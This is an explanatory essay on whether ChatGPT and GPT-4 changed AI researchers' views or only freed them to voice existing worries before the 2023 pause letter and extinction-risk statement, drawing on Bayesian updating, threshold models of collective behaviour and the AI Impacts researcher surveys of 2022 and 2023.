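# Did ChatGPT and GPT-4 change experts' minds before the 2023 AI risk statements?

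## The two statements of 2023 and the two explanations

Many AI researchers, including some of the most eminent in the field, signed two public warnings about advanced AI in 2023. In March, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that has campaigned on large-scale risks from technology since 2014, published an open letter calling for a six-month halt to the training of the most powerful AI systems. It is best known as the pause letter. In May, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published the extinction-risk statement, a single sentence on the risk of human extinction from AI.

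Both statements came soon after OpenAI released two products. ChatGPT, a chatbot that answers written questions in fluent prose, opened to the public on 30 November 2022, and Murray (2023) puts its users at more than 100 million by January. GPT-4, a stronger model of the same kind, followed on 14 March 2023. The pause letter is dated 22 March, eight days later, and the extinction-risk statement appeared on 30 May.

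The signatures have two possible explanations. The researchers may have worried for years and now felt free to admit it, or ChatGPT and GPT-4 may have changed their minds. The organisers of both documents have mostly offered the first explanation, though on a close reading they have also offered the second.

### What the signatories put their names to

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not act quickly. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules. The reasons given ranged from propaganda and lost jobs to nonhuman minds that might one day replace us. People could therefore sign it without believing that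 AI would cause human extinction, and their motives varied enough that Struckman and Kupiec (2023) studied them in *Why They're Worried*, a student paper that was not peer-reviewed.

In the letter's footnotes, the institute cites twelve works for the claim that AI can pose profound risks, and eleven of them date from 2022 or earlier, including Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*. For the claim that AI systems are now "becoming human-competitive at general tasks", it cites two papers, both from 2023 and both about GPT-4. The drafters therefore relied on mostly older work to argue that AI could be dangerous and on new evidence of what it could do, but other signatories may have reasoned differently. According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), its staff wrote the text in consultation with Russell,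 the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and the heads of several other organisations. The remaining signatories learned of the letter only when the institute asked them to sign.

The extinction-risk statement, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, is much shorter, at 22 words. Its signatories declare that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They name no date, AI system or remedy, so a researcher who expects human-level AI in 2090 could sign without contradiction. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told the New York Times that he had kept it brief to unite experts who disagree about the specific risks and about what to do (Roose, 2023, *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*). He also told O'Brien of the Associated Press that nobody was saying the ChatGPT or GPT-4 of the day posed this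 kind of danger.

### How many signed, and who

Counts of the pause letter's signatures differ mainly because people went on signing. On 29 March, when the letter became news, Kahn (2023) reported the count in the headline *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*. Two days later, Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* reported more than 1,800. The institute's FAQ, which has the same date as the Reuters article, claims over 1,800 chief executives and over 1,500 professors. Those figures are hard to reconcile with the Reuters total unless the institute added them later, as it kept revising the page. A year after the letter, Aguirre (2024), writing for the institute in *The Pause Letter*, put the number at more than 30,000 individuals. The institute's own counter showed 31,810 in August 2026. A figure of over 50,000 has also circulated,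 but the organiser's lower number seems safer.

These totals don't measure expert opinion, because anyone could sign, and the institute admits that pranksters added false names before it tightened its checks. A much smaller group of signatories made the letter newsworthy. In *FLI open letter*, a post on a forum where AI risk was a familiar topic, Stein-Perlman (2023) highlighted Bengio, Russell, Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari, among others.

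The extinction-risk statement had more than 350 signatories at its launch, by Roose's count. The Center for AI Safety checked them more carefully, verifying each by email or personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio signed, as did the heads of three leading laboratories, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Yann LeCun did not sign. He led AI research at Meta and had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Hinton and Bengio for their work on neural networks.

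Bengio and Russell signed both documents. O'Brien reports that leaders at OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had not signed the pause letter and had rejected a voluntary halt, yet Altman, Hassabis and two senior Microsoft executives signed the May statement. This is weak evidence that their view of the danger had changed in two months, because the pause letter called for them to stop work and the May statement committed them to nothing in particular. Whether people sign depends on what signing commits them to as well as on what they believe, which complicates every inference from the lists of names.

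### The case for disclosure

Here, a *held concern* is a worry about AI that someone already had before ChatGPT but did not state publicly. *Disclosure* is the public statement of a held concern, with no change in the belief itself. The best-known expression of this idea comes from Hendrycks. Roose reports him as saying that the statement was a "coming-out" for some industry leaders who had voiced their concerns only in private. Only "coming-out" is a direct quotation, but Hendrycks then rejected in his own words the notion that there were just a handful of "doomers": "many people privately would express concerns about these things." He similarly told O'Brien that the organisers had to get people to "come out of the closet" because many had been "silently speaking among each other".

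Max Tegmark, the MIT professor who leads the Future of Life Institute, gave a similar account of the pause letter. In *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact* (Albergotti, 2023), an interview six months after the letter appeared, he recalled "a huge amount of pent up anxiety" among people who feared being branded Luddites if they spoke. He said his main goal was to make that conversation feel safe. The institute likewise wrote in its FAQ that the letter expressed a "huge undercurrent of concern".

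The economist Timur Kuran calls one version of this *preference falsification*, which means publicly stating a view that differs from one's private view because of social pressure. Saying that a worried researcher did this, for example by telling a reporter that such fears were science fiction, is a stronger charge than saying the researcher kept quiet. Hendrycks and Tegmark describe people who kept quiet or confided in colleagues, but neither claims that many of them publicly denied their fears.

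Experts who worried about extinction certainly had reason to fear ridicule. David Krueger, a Cambridge computer scientist who helped to promote the extinction-risk statement, told O'Brien that people used to mock him for his concerns, and that colleagues hesitated because they did not want to seem to be talking about machine consciousness or magic. The Center for AI Safety recalled in its newsletter that the White House press secretary had laughed at the idea of extinction from AI only a few months earlier. The center designed the statement to address this problem. In the preamble, it described concerns about the most severe risks as difficult to voice and said the statement was meant partly to create "common knowledge", so that people who shared the worry would know that others did too. In the launch post, *Statement on AI Extinction*, the center hoped to move the subject further into the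 Overton window, the range of opinions people can express without being dismissed as cranks. The order in which the statement circulated is consistent with this plan. It went first to a few famous scientists, including Hinton, and then to the laboratories, where employees could see who had already signed.

The disclosure explanation requires that the private worry predate ChatGPT. Hendrycks establishes, at most, that the concern was private, and he does not say how old it was. Someone who tried ChatGPT in December 2022, grew alarmed over the winter, confided in a colleague and signed in May would also have had a coming-out, despite having changed their mind after the release. Krueger's worry did predate ChatGPT, but he had evidently not hidden it, since people mocked him for it. Hendrycks and Tegmark were well placed to know about private conversations, but they also had a reason to play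 them up, because they were running campaigns that gained from the impression that many people silently shared their concern.

### The case for updating

*Updating* means changing one's beliefs because of new evidence or arguments. On this account, ChatGPT and GPT-4 were the evidence. Researchers had watched language models improve for years, but many expected fluent general conversation, passable reasoning and broad common knowledge to be far off. Then they could test a system that seemed to have all three. Those who had thought of the dangers of human-level AI as a problem for their grandchildren had to reconsider.

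Tegmark gave this explanation too, in the same answer as his remark about pent-up anxiety. Three years earlier, he said, most experts had thought that an AI with such a command of language was decades away, "and then GPT-4 gave us that". He said he had seen "a huge shift in timelines" among company leaders and research colleagues. The institute's FAQ mentions the undercurrent of concern, but also says the institute assumes that human-level AI will come "sooner than many expected". Even the preamble to the extinction-risk statement refers to a growing number of experts who take the severe risks seriously, which implies that some of them had not been worried all along.

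Some signatories say themselves that they changed their minds. Hinton told MIT Technology Review that he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether machines would become more intelligent than people, a remark that Fortune reprinted the day after the statement appeared. It is hard to read this as him revealing a view he had long held in private. But he also said he had left Google to speak more freely, and he may have both changed his mind and felt freer to say so after leaving. LeCun had seen the same models, and Fortune found his position apparently unchanged from four years before, so GPT-4 did not lead everyone who understood the technology to the same conclusion.

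The short time between the models' release and the statements supports both explanations. Signatures should follow soon after release whether the new models changed researchers' beliefs or led journalists and politicians who had been using a chatbot to take warnings about AI seriously. One commenter beneath Stein-Perlman's post, who had already been thinking that it was time for a global moratorium, thought the letter was well timed to reach people while "the shock of GPT-4 is still fresh". So ChatGPT may well have caused the signatures without changing the signatories' beliefs about AI.

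### Dates, dangers and the price of speaking

"Changing one's mind about AI" can mean several things, and a signature does not reveal which.

A person might revise their *timeline*, the estimate of when AI will reach a stated level, usually human level. They might revise the *conditional risk*, the probability of catastrophe on the assumption that human-level AI is built, whenever that happens. Roughly speaking, the danger a person sees over the next twenty years is the product of two numbers:

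risk within twenty years = chance that human-level AI arrives within twenty years × conditional risk

Suppose, with invented figures, that in 2021 a researcher gives human-level AI a 20% chance of arriving within twenty years and puts the conditional risk at 10%. The near-term risk is then 2%. After GPT-4 appears, the researcher raises the chance of arrival to 60%. This triples the near-term risk to 6%, although the researcher thinks human-level AI is no more dangerous than before. A colleague with the same starting figures might keep the same timeline but raise the conditional risk to 30% after watching companies rush chatbots to market. The colleague's near-term risk would also be 6%, and the two could sign the same statement even though they had changed their minds about different things.

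(The formula treats the two numbers as independent, and they may not be. A shorter timeline leaves less time to prepare, which can push the conditional risk up as well. Tegmark told Albergotti that people had not worried much about losing control to machines "because they figured we have decades to sort that out". The argument he had in mind was Alan Turing's, from 1951. Nobody needed GPT-4 to learn it, only to feel its urgency.)

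Finally, a person might leave both numbers unchanged but reconsider whether speaking out is worthwhile. A researcher who has privately put the near-term risk at 6% since 2018 may have said nothing because colleagues would have sneered and no government would have listened. By May 2023, Hinton has signed and ministers are willing to listen. The researcher now decides that speaking out is worthwhile and signs too, disclosing a belief about AI that has not changed in five years.

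These possibilities can be mixed within one person, and they were surely mixed across several hundred. An AI company executive may have had other reasons too. The headline of a Los Angeles Times article, *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023), raised the possibility of a marketing ploy, and O'Brien reports, without naming them, that critics thought such warnings hyped the companies' products. This suspicion has some force against people who sell AI models, but it explains rather little about the professors.

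### What the signatures are evidence of

If new AI systems changed the signatories' minds, their signatures are new evidence about AI. Outsiders who cannot judge the systems themselves then have reason to change their views too, because people who understood the technology learned something from those systems. Outsiders should not treat each signature as independent evidence, though, because the signatories were all looking at the same few models and often at one another's reactions.

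If the signatories were disclosing worries they already held, their signatures are belated evidence of older opinions. That evidence can still be valuable to an outsider who had taken the experts' silence for confidence, and who should now become more worried. But an outsider who had already read the anonymous surveys of AI researchers from before ChatGPT should hardly change their view, because that would mean counting the same opinions twice. The signatures also wouldn't show that GPT-4 was more alarming than its predecessors. Older worries do have one advantage over new ones, because the excitement over chatbots cannot have produced them.

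The two explanations also imply different things about the people who did not sign. If social pressure had kept concern hidden, some of those still silent in June 2023 were probably worried too, and the lists of signatories understate how many experts saw a serious danger. If experts changed their minds because of the models, a researcher who had used GPT-4 and still declined to sign may simply have found it unpersuasive.

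## What a changed belief and a disclosed belief would each look like

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how far GPT-4 should have moved a researcher who had thought human-level AI unlikely. The rule is simplest in terms of odds, the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

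The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The researcher who in 2021 gives human-level AI a 20% chance of arriving within twenty years starts with odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25. The researcher also thinks that a system as capable as GPT-4 has a 50% chance of existing by 2023 if human-level AI is that close, and a 10% chance if it is further off. When GPT-4 appears, the likelihood ratio is 50% ÷ 10% = 5, so the odds rise to 0.25 × 5 = 1.25, a probability of about 56%.

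With the conditional risk still at 10%, the risk of catastrophe within twenty years goes from 2% to 5.6%.

These figures are invented, and the result depends heavily on the likelihood ratio of five. A researcher would get that ratio only if, before 2023, they had thought that something like GPT-4 would probably not come so soon unless human-level AI was close. Someone who expected bigger language models to produce a fluent chatbot by 2023 whether or not human-level AI was close would put both chances at, say, 50%. Their likelihood ratio would be 1, and their estimate would stay at 20%.

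How surprised a researcher was by GPT-4 also doesn't show whether it changed their mind. A second researcher might give GPT-4 a 5% chance of existing by 2023 if human-level AI was close and a 1% chance otherwise. Their overall chance for GPT-4 would be less than 2%, compared with 18% for the first researcher, so they would be far more surprised to see it. But the ratio between the two chances is still five, and both researchers end up 56% confident that human-level AI is close. A third researcher, who gave GPT-4 a 1% chance in either case, would be more surprised than either of them but would have no reason to change their timeline.

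A real update must also be able to go the other way. If 2023 had ended without anything like GPT-4, the first researcher should have lowered the 20% to about 12%. Someone who would have grown more worried no matter what the laboratories released is not responding to the evidence.

A similar change could also have built up from smaller results. Ten independent results between 2020 and 2023, each 1.17 times as likely if human-level AI was close as if it was not, would together multiply the odds that it was close by about 4.8. A researcher who followed all ten would have changed their mind almost as much as the first researcher did, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 would account for only the last part of the change.

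### Why some experts should barely move

Hinton said in 2023 that he had changed his views, while LeCun apparently kept his. Two people can see the same chatbot, apply Bayes' rule correctly, and still reach very different conclusions, so this difference doesn't show that either man was unreasonable or rule out GPT-4 as the cause of Hinton's change.

The table gives the new probability of human-level AI within twenty years for four starting points and three likelihood ratios.

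| Probability before GPT-4 | Ratio of 1 | Ratio of 2 | Ratio of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 4% | 9% |
| 20% | 20% | 33% | 56% |
| 50% | 50% | 67% | 83% |
| 90% | 90% | 95% | 98% |

Even if everyone agrees on a ratio of five, a researcher who began at 2% still thinks human-level AI within twenty years is very unlikely, while one who began at 50% now thinks it likely. People who began at around 30% change their estimates the most, in percentage points. The estimates of those who were already convinced can't rise much further, so GPT-4 may have barely changed the views of a veteran of the AI-safety debate who signed in 2023.

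Experts can also disagree about the ratio because they disagree about how the technology works. A researcher who thinks that language models are leading to human-level AI will read GPT-4 as a sign of how far the field has come. Another researcher may think that language models imitate the surface of human writing and that human-level AI will need a different method. This researcher will see GPT-4 as an impressive product that was about as likely to appear on a long timeline as on a short one. GPT-4 might even lengthen the timeline, if its success draws money and talent away from the method that would have worked.

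A sceptic who did not change his mind therefore doesn't refute the claim that other experts did. But if nearly all well-informed experts had kept their views, the claim that ChatGPT changed experts' minds would be false, however good their reasons. LeCun's case alone is very little evidence of what share of experts changed their minds.

Declining to sign is even weaker evidence. With the conditional risk unchanged at 10%, the researcher who went from 2% to 9% has more than quadrupled their estimate of the near-term risk, from 0.2% to 0.9%. That researcher has changed their mind, but may still decline to sign because they think it is silly to put AI alongside nuclear war.

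### One changed mind and ten signatures

Bayes' rule covers what people believe but not whether they say it. The most useful tool for studying disclosure is the sociologist Mark Granovetter's threshold model. His *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) studies choices, such as joining a riot or a strike, whose benefits and drawbacks depend on how many others have already made them. Each person has a *threshold*, the number or proportion of others who must act before that person will.

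Granovetter's best-known example is a crowd of 100 people in a square. One person has a threshold of 0 and will riot alone, another has a threshold of 1 and will join once one other person is rioting, and so on up to 99. The first person breaks a window, the second joins in, then the third, until all 100 are rioting. If the person whose threshold is 1 is replaced by someone whose threshold is 2, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody joins in. Newspapers would describe a mob of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second, although the two crowds are almost identical. Granovetter concludes that "it is hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes."

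The same thing can happen with ten researchers who are worried about AI but reluctant to say so, and whose thresholds are 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. Two of them would speak after one colleague had, but nobody will go first, so all ten stay silent and an outsider sees no sign of worry. Then one of the two tries GPT-4, becomes much more worried and decides to speak regardless of what the others do, which lowers that researcher's threshold from 1 to 0. The other follows, then the researcher who was waiting for two, and so on until all ten have signed.

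Suppose ten experts sign a risk statement after GPT-4's release. One has changed their mind, and the other nine are disclosing a belief they already held. GPT-4 caused all ten signatures, since nobody would have spoken without it, so we can't infer from the number of signatures how many people changed their minds.

It can mislead in the opposite direction too. Suppose GPT-4 alarms the eight most cautious of the original ten enough to lower each of their thresholds to 1. Everybody is now waiting for just one other person to speak, so nobody signs, even though eight people have changed their minds.

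*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) gives the exact condition for everyone to join. At every stage, more people must have had their thresholds met than have already acted. The ten researchers meet this condition by only one person each time, so the chain would have stopped at four signatures if the researcher with a threshold of 4 had needed 5. Small changes can have large effects even when thresholds aren't evenly spaced. Granovetter also gave his crowd of 100 a bell-shaped spread of thresholds with an average of 25. When the standard deviation was just under 12.2, about six people rioted, and when it was just over, nearly all of them did.

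### Who speaks first

A threshold describes only a person's behaviour. It depends on both what they believe and what they would risk by speaking, so it may be high because they are unworried or timid, or because their employer would object. Granovetter expected teachers without tenure to wait longer than tenured colleagues to join a strike. Likewise, a retired professor and a junior engineer at an AI company might be equally afraid of AI but have very different thresholds.

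*Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) distinguishes what a person says in public from their *private preference*, the position they would take in a secret ballot. In deciding what to say in public, the person weighs their reputation, which improves as more people take the same side, against the discomfort of saying something they don't believe. People with the strongest private views find pretending most uncomfortable, so they need the fewest others on their side before they speak.

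Kuran wanted to know why the revolutions in France, Russia and Iran surprised nearly everyone, including people who had worked to bring them about. He argued that citizens who hid their dislike of the government made it look secure. In *Now out of Never*, a later article on the fall of communism, Kuran (1991) added that East Europeans had misled themselves as well as everyone else about the chances of an uprising. Ten silent researchers are in much the same position, since each takes the silence of the other nine as a sign that worry is rare.

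Kuran argues that a shift in private opinion can create the conditions for a revolution but can't start one by itself. In one of his cases, a fifth of the public fully supports the opposition in private, yet nobody does so openly. Likewise, in the example of the ten, GPT-4 set off the signatures only because the researcher it alarmed became willing to speak alone. If it had alarmed someone whose threshold dropped from 9 to 3, nobody would have signed.

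Even the first person to speak may have held the same view of AI all along. Speaking may have become easier, for example because the person had left a company, as Hinton left Google. Or they may have come to think that more colleagues shared their worry, which is what the Center for AI Safety hoped to achieve by creating "common knowledge". For Kuran, revealing how many people are hiding their views can itself prompt them to speak, provided enough of them are ready to. Chance can also start the process. When Macy and Evtushenko gave their simulated people a small probability of acting before their thresholds were met, action could suddenly spread through groups with no natural leader. A worried researcher who was unusually frank with a journalist might have had the same effect.

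The ten-person example counts every speaker equally, so it understates the influence of famous names. Kuran gives more weight to a lieutenant in the capital than to a peasant in a remote district. In one of Granovetter's calculations, a man who won't riot until half the crowd has joined does so when only 48% have, because he counts his friends twice and most of them are already rioting. If researchers count Hinton's signature as equal to five others, it can bring in people for whom four lesser-known colleagues' signatures would not have been enough. So it made sense for the Center for AI Safety to approach a few eminent scientists before the laboratories.

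Some late signers may have been neither disclosing a belief they already held nor responding to GPT-4. Kuran points out that once a movement looks likely to win, people who privately prefer the old order will join it. Similarly, a researcher with no particular fear of AI might sign because everyone else in the department has. Others may come to believe in the danger because people they respect do, taking Hinton's alarm, for example, as their evidence rather than the chatbot itself. Granovetter's model covers this case too, because he applied it to rumours, where the threshold is the number of people someone must hear a rumour from before believing it enough to repeat it.

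### What each explanation predicts

The sociologist Max Weber observed that when it starts to rain, people in the street put up their umbrellas at the same time without paying attention to one another. Granovetter cites this as a case where thresholds would be of little interest, though he adds that some people surely do look at their neighbours' umbrellas. If updating explains the signatures, GPT-4 was like the rain, and researchers each responded to it separately. If disclosure explains them, the researchers had already been worried for years and were waiting for someone else to speak publicly first.

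Anonymous surveys before and after GPT-4 would distinguish the two accounts most clearly. Suppose the ten researchers all sign a risk statement. If nine had privately put the near-term risk at 5.6% since 2018 and the tenth went from 2% to 5.6% on seeing GPT-4, the average would rise from 5.2% to 5.6%, a change small enough to be mistaken for noise. If all ten had begun at 2% and updated, the average would rise from 2% to 5.6%.

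But the survey's wording matters. All ten could have changed their minds only about when human-level AI will arrive, while still putting the risk that it ends in disaster at 10%. A question about that risk would then show no change, and a careless reader would take this as proof that they had only disclosed what they already believed. Only a question about timing would reveal the change.

If researchers were disclosing worries they already held, they should also have expressed much more worry anonymously than in public before ChatGPT, and that gap should have narrowed during 2023 as they voiced more of that worry publicly. If they had only changed their minds, there would have been no such gap, and worry would have risen together in anonymous and public answers. If anonymous worry rose and the gap also narrowed, both explanations would be partly right.

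The gap between experts' private and public views is hard to measure, because most of those who were privately worried probably kept quiet and so left no public answer to compare. The public record from before ChatGPT would then include the unworried and a few people known to be worried, but leave out the other worried experts. If signatories were instead less worried in private than in public, that would suggest they had signed to go along with their colleagues.

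Timing is ambiguous evidence of whether experts changed their beliefs or disclosed ones they already held. If they changed their minds, their beliefs should have shifted soon after they saw the evidence, whether or not anyone else had spoken, and a private email or forecast from the winter of 2022–23 might show it. If they were disclosing an existing belief, it should appear in private records from before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022, and their public statements should follow other people's. Signatures would come in bursts after a famous name appeared, and the people with the least to lose would sign first. But bursts would also occur if researchers were learning from one another.

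Someone who changed their mind should be able to say what changed it, ideally something they saw AI do that they had expected to be decades away. Someone who disclosed a belief they already held should have older reasons, such as an argument from Turing or Bostrom, and should explain why they spoke when they did by a change in their circumstances, perhaps a new job or seeing colleagues sign. A person who cites an old argument could still have updated, since a shorter timeline may have made that argument urgent.

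People can misremember why they believed something. Kuran notes that after a revolution, many people say they lost faith in the old regime earlier than they did, because it has become prudent to have opposed it early. They aren't necessarily lying. In psychological experiments he cites, people who have learned how something turned out overestimate how much they knew beforehand, and training reduces this error but doesn't eliminate it. Alexis de Tocqueville avoided the problem in his history of the French Revolution by relying almost entirely on documents written before the Revolution.

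Worrying about AI became much more prestigious in 2023, so some researchers who changed their minds that spring may now remember having been uneasy all along. That would make a changed belief look like a disclosed one. Conversely, researchers who had hidden their worries may be tempted to say that the evidence changed their minds, because that is more flattering to a scientist than admitting they feared what their colleagues would think. It is hard to say which distortion is larger. A dated paper, email or forecast from before ChatGPT is better evidence than either kind of recollection.

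The last group is people who knew the models before the public did. An engineer who had been testing a prototype of GPT-4 since September 2022 learned almost nothing new about what the system could do from its launch in March 2023. Updating predicts that the engineer's beliefs changed when they first used the prototype and hardly moved at the launch. The same applies, to a lesser degree, to researchers outside the company who had followed each new language model closely, while specialists in distant branches of AI should have been the most surprised. Disclosure predicts no such pattern, because the engineer would have been waiting for others to speak or for permission, like everyone else, and should have spoken at the same time as they did.

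This engineer is hard to classify under the definitions. If the prototype caused the alarm in September, the engineer already held the concern when ChatGPT came out in November, and signing the extinction-risk statement in May was disclosure. But GPT-4 would still have changed the engineer's mind, eight months before the signature.

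## The researcher surveys of 2022 and 2023

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, surveyed AI researchers anonymously in the summer of 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out. It put nearly the same questions to a larger sample in October 2023, after the release of GPT-4. Over those fourteen months, the date by which researchers gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving moved thirteen years earlier. Their estimates of the danger did not rise, and on some measures they fell.

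### Who answered

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues compare the two surveys in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, published in the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research in October 2025. For the first survey, which ran from 12 June to 3 August 2022, the team wrote to a random half of the people who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and 738 answered, a response rate of 17%. For the second, which ran from 5 to 24 October 2023, the team wrote to everyone it could find who had published in 2022 at those conferences or at four other venues (ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI and the Journal of Machine Learning Research), and 2,778 answered, a response rate of 15%.

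The invitations were deliberately vague so that people would not decide whether to take part based on how worried they were. In 2023 they gave the subject as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. The team also offered $50 each to one trial group and nothing to another. When more of the paid group answered, the team offered the money to everybody.

Katja Grace has led the survey since its first round in 2016. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the methods, she writes that the questions have stayed almost entirely the same, so results from different years can be compared. Each person saw a random selection of the questions, to keep the survey short.

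### How three guesses become a date

*High-level machine intelligence*, or HLMI, is the surveys' term for human-level AI, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts told respondents to consider whether this was feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it. It also told them to ignore tasks such as jury service, where being human is part of the job, and to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

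Half of the respondents said how many years it would take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90% (the *fixed-probabilities* framing). The other half said how likely HLMI was within 10, 20 and 40 years (the *fixed-years* framing). The two halves gave different forecasts, even though respondents were assigned to them at random. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the raw answers from 2023. With fixed probabilities, the median answer for a 50% chance was 20 years. With fixed years, the median answer was 30% for 20 years and reached 50% only at 40 years. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) say in their preprint that they do not know which framing is more accurate, so they give both equal weight.

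To combine the answers, the team fits a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each person's three points, which gives a probability for every future year. The team then averages these curves year by year and finds the year when the average reaches 50%. If one researcher's curve is at 90% in 2043 and another's is at 10%, the combined date for the pair is 2043, although neither researcher puts the chance of HLMI by then near 50%.

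Adamczewski found faults in this procedure. A gamma curve has two adjustable numbers, so it can pass exactly through only two of a person's three points, and it sometimes misses the third badly. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. When Adamczewski used more flexible curves that matched every point, the overall results hardly changed. The method of averaging mattered far more. When he took the median of the curves instead of the mean, and pooled the HLMI answers with those to a similar question about occupations, the date with a 50% chance moved from 2047 to 2073.

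He has very little confidence that the median is the better choice, and he would prefer that nobody reduced the results to a single year. Quoting 2047 as what AI researchers believe relies on several judgement calls. He reanalysed only the 2023 answers, so his work shows how sensitive the date is to the method of analysis, but not how much of the change since 2022 would remain under a different method.

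### Thirteen years in fourteen months

The table gives the main results of the first three surveys.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year by which HLMI has a 50% chance | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Year by which full automation of labour has a 50% chance | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Median probability of an extremely good outcome from HLMI | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Median probability of an extremely bad outcome from HLMI | 5% | 5% | 5% |
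| Share wanting society to prioritise AI safety research more | 49% | 68% | 70% |

(AI Impacts first gave the 2022 date for HLMI as 2059, and some accounts still do. Grace and colleagues attribute the difference to small changes in their code and in how they cleaned the data.)

If researchers had not changed their views, the forecast date would have stayed the same. It nearly did between 2016 and 2022, moving by one year in six years, but it then moved by thirteen years in little more than one. Grace and colleagues tested the second change among respondents given the fixed-probabilities framing. They used Yuen's test, which compares averages after setting aside the most extreme answers. The p-value was .0001, meaning that if the two groups had held the same views, a gap at least that large would appear about one time in ten thousand.

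The change between the surveys is smaller than the gap between the two framings. In 2023, the combined answers from each half of the respondents put the 50% point 17 years away under one framing and 34 years away under the other. This gap makes each survey's estimate unreliable, but it affects the change between them less, because both surveys split their respondents evenly between the same two framings. Even the 34-year figure is shorter than the 37 years that the 2022 survey gave with both framings combined.

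The expected date for full automation of labour, when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, moved 48 years earlier. This shift is larger than the one for HLMI but is weaker evidence, because the same date had moved 28 years later between 2016 and 2022, and because it is hard to see why automating every occupation should take some seventy years longer than automating every task. Grace and colleagues can't explain the gap, but they suggest that the word "occupation" may make people think of physical work, or that considering particular jobs first, as this question required, may change the answer. Still, the date moved in the same direction as the one for HLMI, and the p-value was .0052.

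Forecasts for nearer milestones changed much less. Both surveys covered 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry, writing a good high-school history essay or beating humans at Angry Birds. The expected dates became earlier for 21 tasks and later for 11, and the average was one year earlier. The date by which respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance also moved only slightly, from 2029 to 2027. Respondents expected most of the tasks within ten years, so those dates had less room to move, but the date for a 50% chance of HLMI also moved more in proportion, from 37 years away to 24. Perhaps seeing one system write essays, code and hold a conversation changed researchers' views of how soon a single machine might do all the tasks more than their views of any one task. The surveys can't confirm this, because nobody asked respondents why they chose their dates.

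One result fits poorly with the idea that ChatGPT and GPT-4 changed researchers' minds. AI Impacts asked respondents whether progress in their own area of AI had been faster in the first or the second half of their time working in it. The share who said the second half was 67% in 2016, 56% in 2022, and 60% in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. A specialist in robotics or computer vision would not have counted ChatGPT as progress in their own area, which may explain why the figure rose so little from 2022 to 2023.

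### The danger did not seem to grow

AI Impacts also asked how good or bad HLMI would be for humanity in the long run. Respondents had to assume that HLMI would exist at some point and divide 100% probability among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad (for example, human extinction).

The median for an extremely bad outcome was 5% in all three surveys. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents who gave at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. The mean for extremely good outcomes also fell slightly, so respondents had become less extreme rather than simply more optimistic. The median can stay at 5% even when many answers shift from 10% to 5%, because people tend to answer in round numbers.

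The share of respondents who wanted more safety research rose from 68% in 2022 to 70% in 2023. Only 263 people answered that question in 2022, so a two-point difference could easily be due to chance. The larger rise, from 49% to 68%, came before ChatGPT.

Answers to other questions that assumed HLMI were just as stable. AI Impacts asked about the argument that once AI does nearly all research and development, a feedback loop could speed up technological progress more than tenfold within five years. In both 2022 and 2023, the median respondent thought this argument had about an even chance of being broadly right. The median respondent also gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at every profession within two years of HLMI, unchanged since 2016.

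Researchers came to expect human-level AI sooner, but on average their views of what would happen next did not change. The outcome question measures how risky they think human-level AI would be if it were built. An earlier arrival need not change that estimate, even though it brings the danger closer.

The published figures suggest, roughly, that the chance of catastrophe within twenty years either rose by more than half between the two surveys or stayed the same, depending on which average is used. Interpolating linearly between the 10% and 50% dates gives about a 27% chance of HLMI within twenty years in the 2022 survey and 42% in the 2023 survey. Multiplying by the median conditional risk of 5% gives a chance of catastrophe of about 1.3% in 2022 and 2.1% in 2023. Using the mean, which fell from 14% to 9%, gives 3.8% in both years. Multiplying averages in this way is only safe if the people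 with the shortest timelines aren't also the most worried.

A question about the risk within a set period would have settled this. AI Impacts gave each respondent one of three versions of a question about AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, and one version specified that this would happen within a hundred years. That version was new in 2023, so there is no earlier figure to compare it with. A comparison would probably not have revealed much anyway, because the 2023 respondents put the chance of HLMI at 80% by 2110, and over a century it makes little difference whether the chance reaches 50% in 2047 or 2060. A limit of twenty years would have been far more revealing.

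### What researchers already thought in 2022

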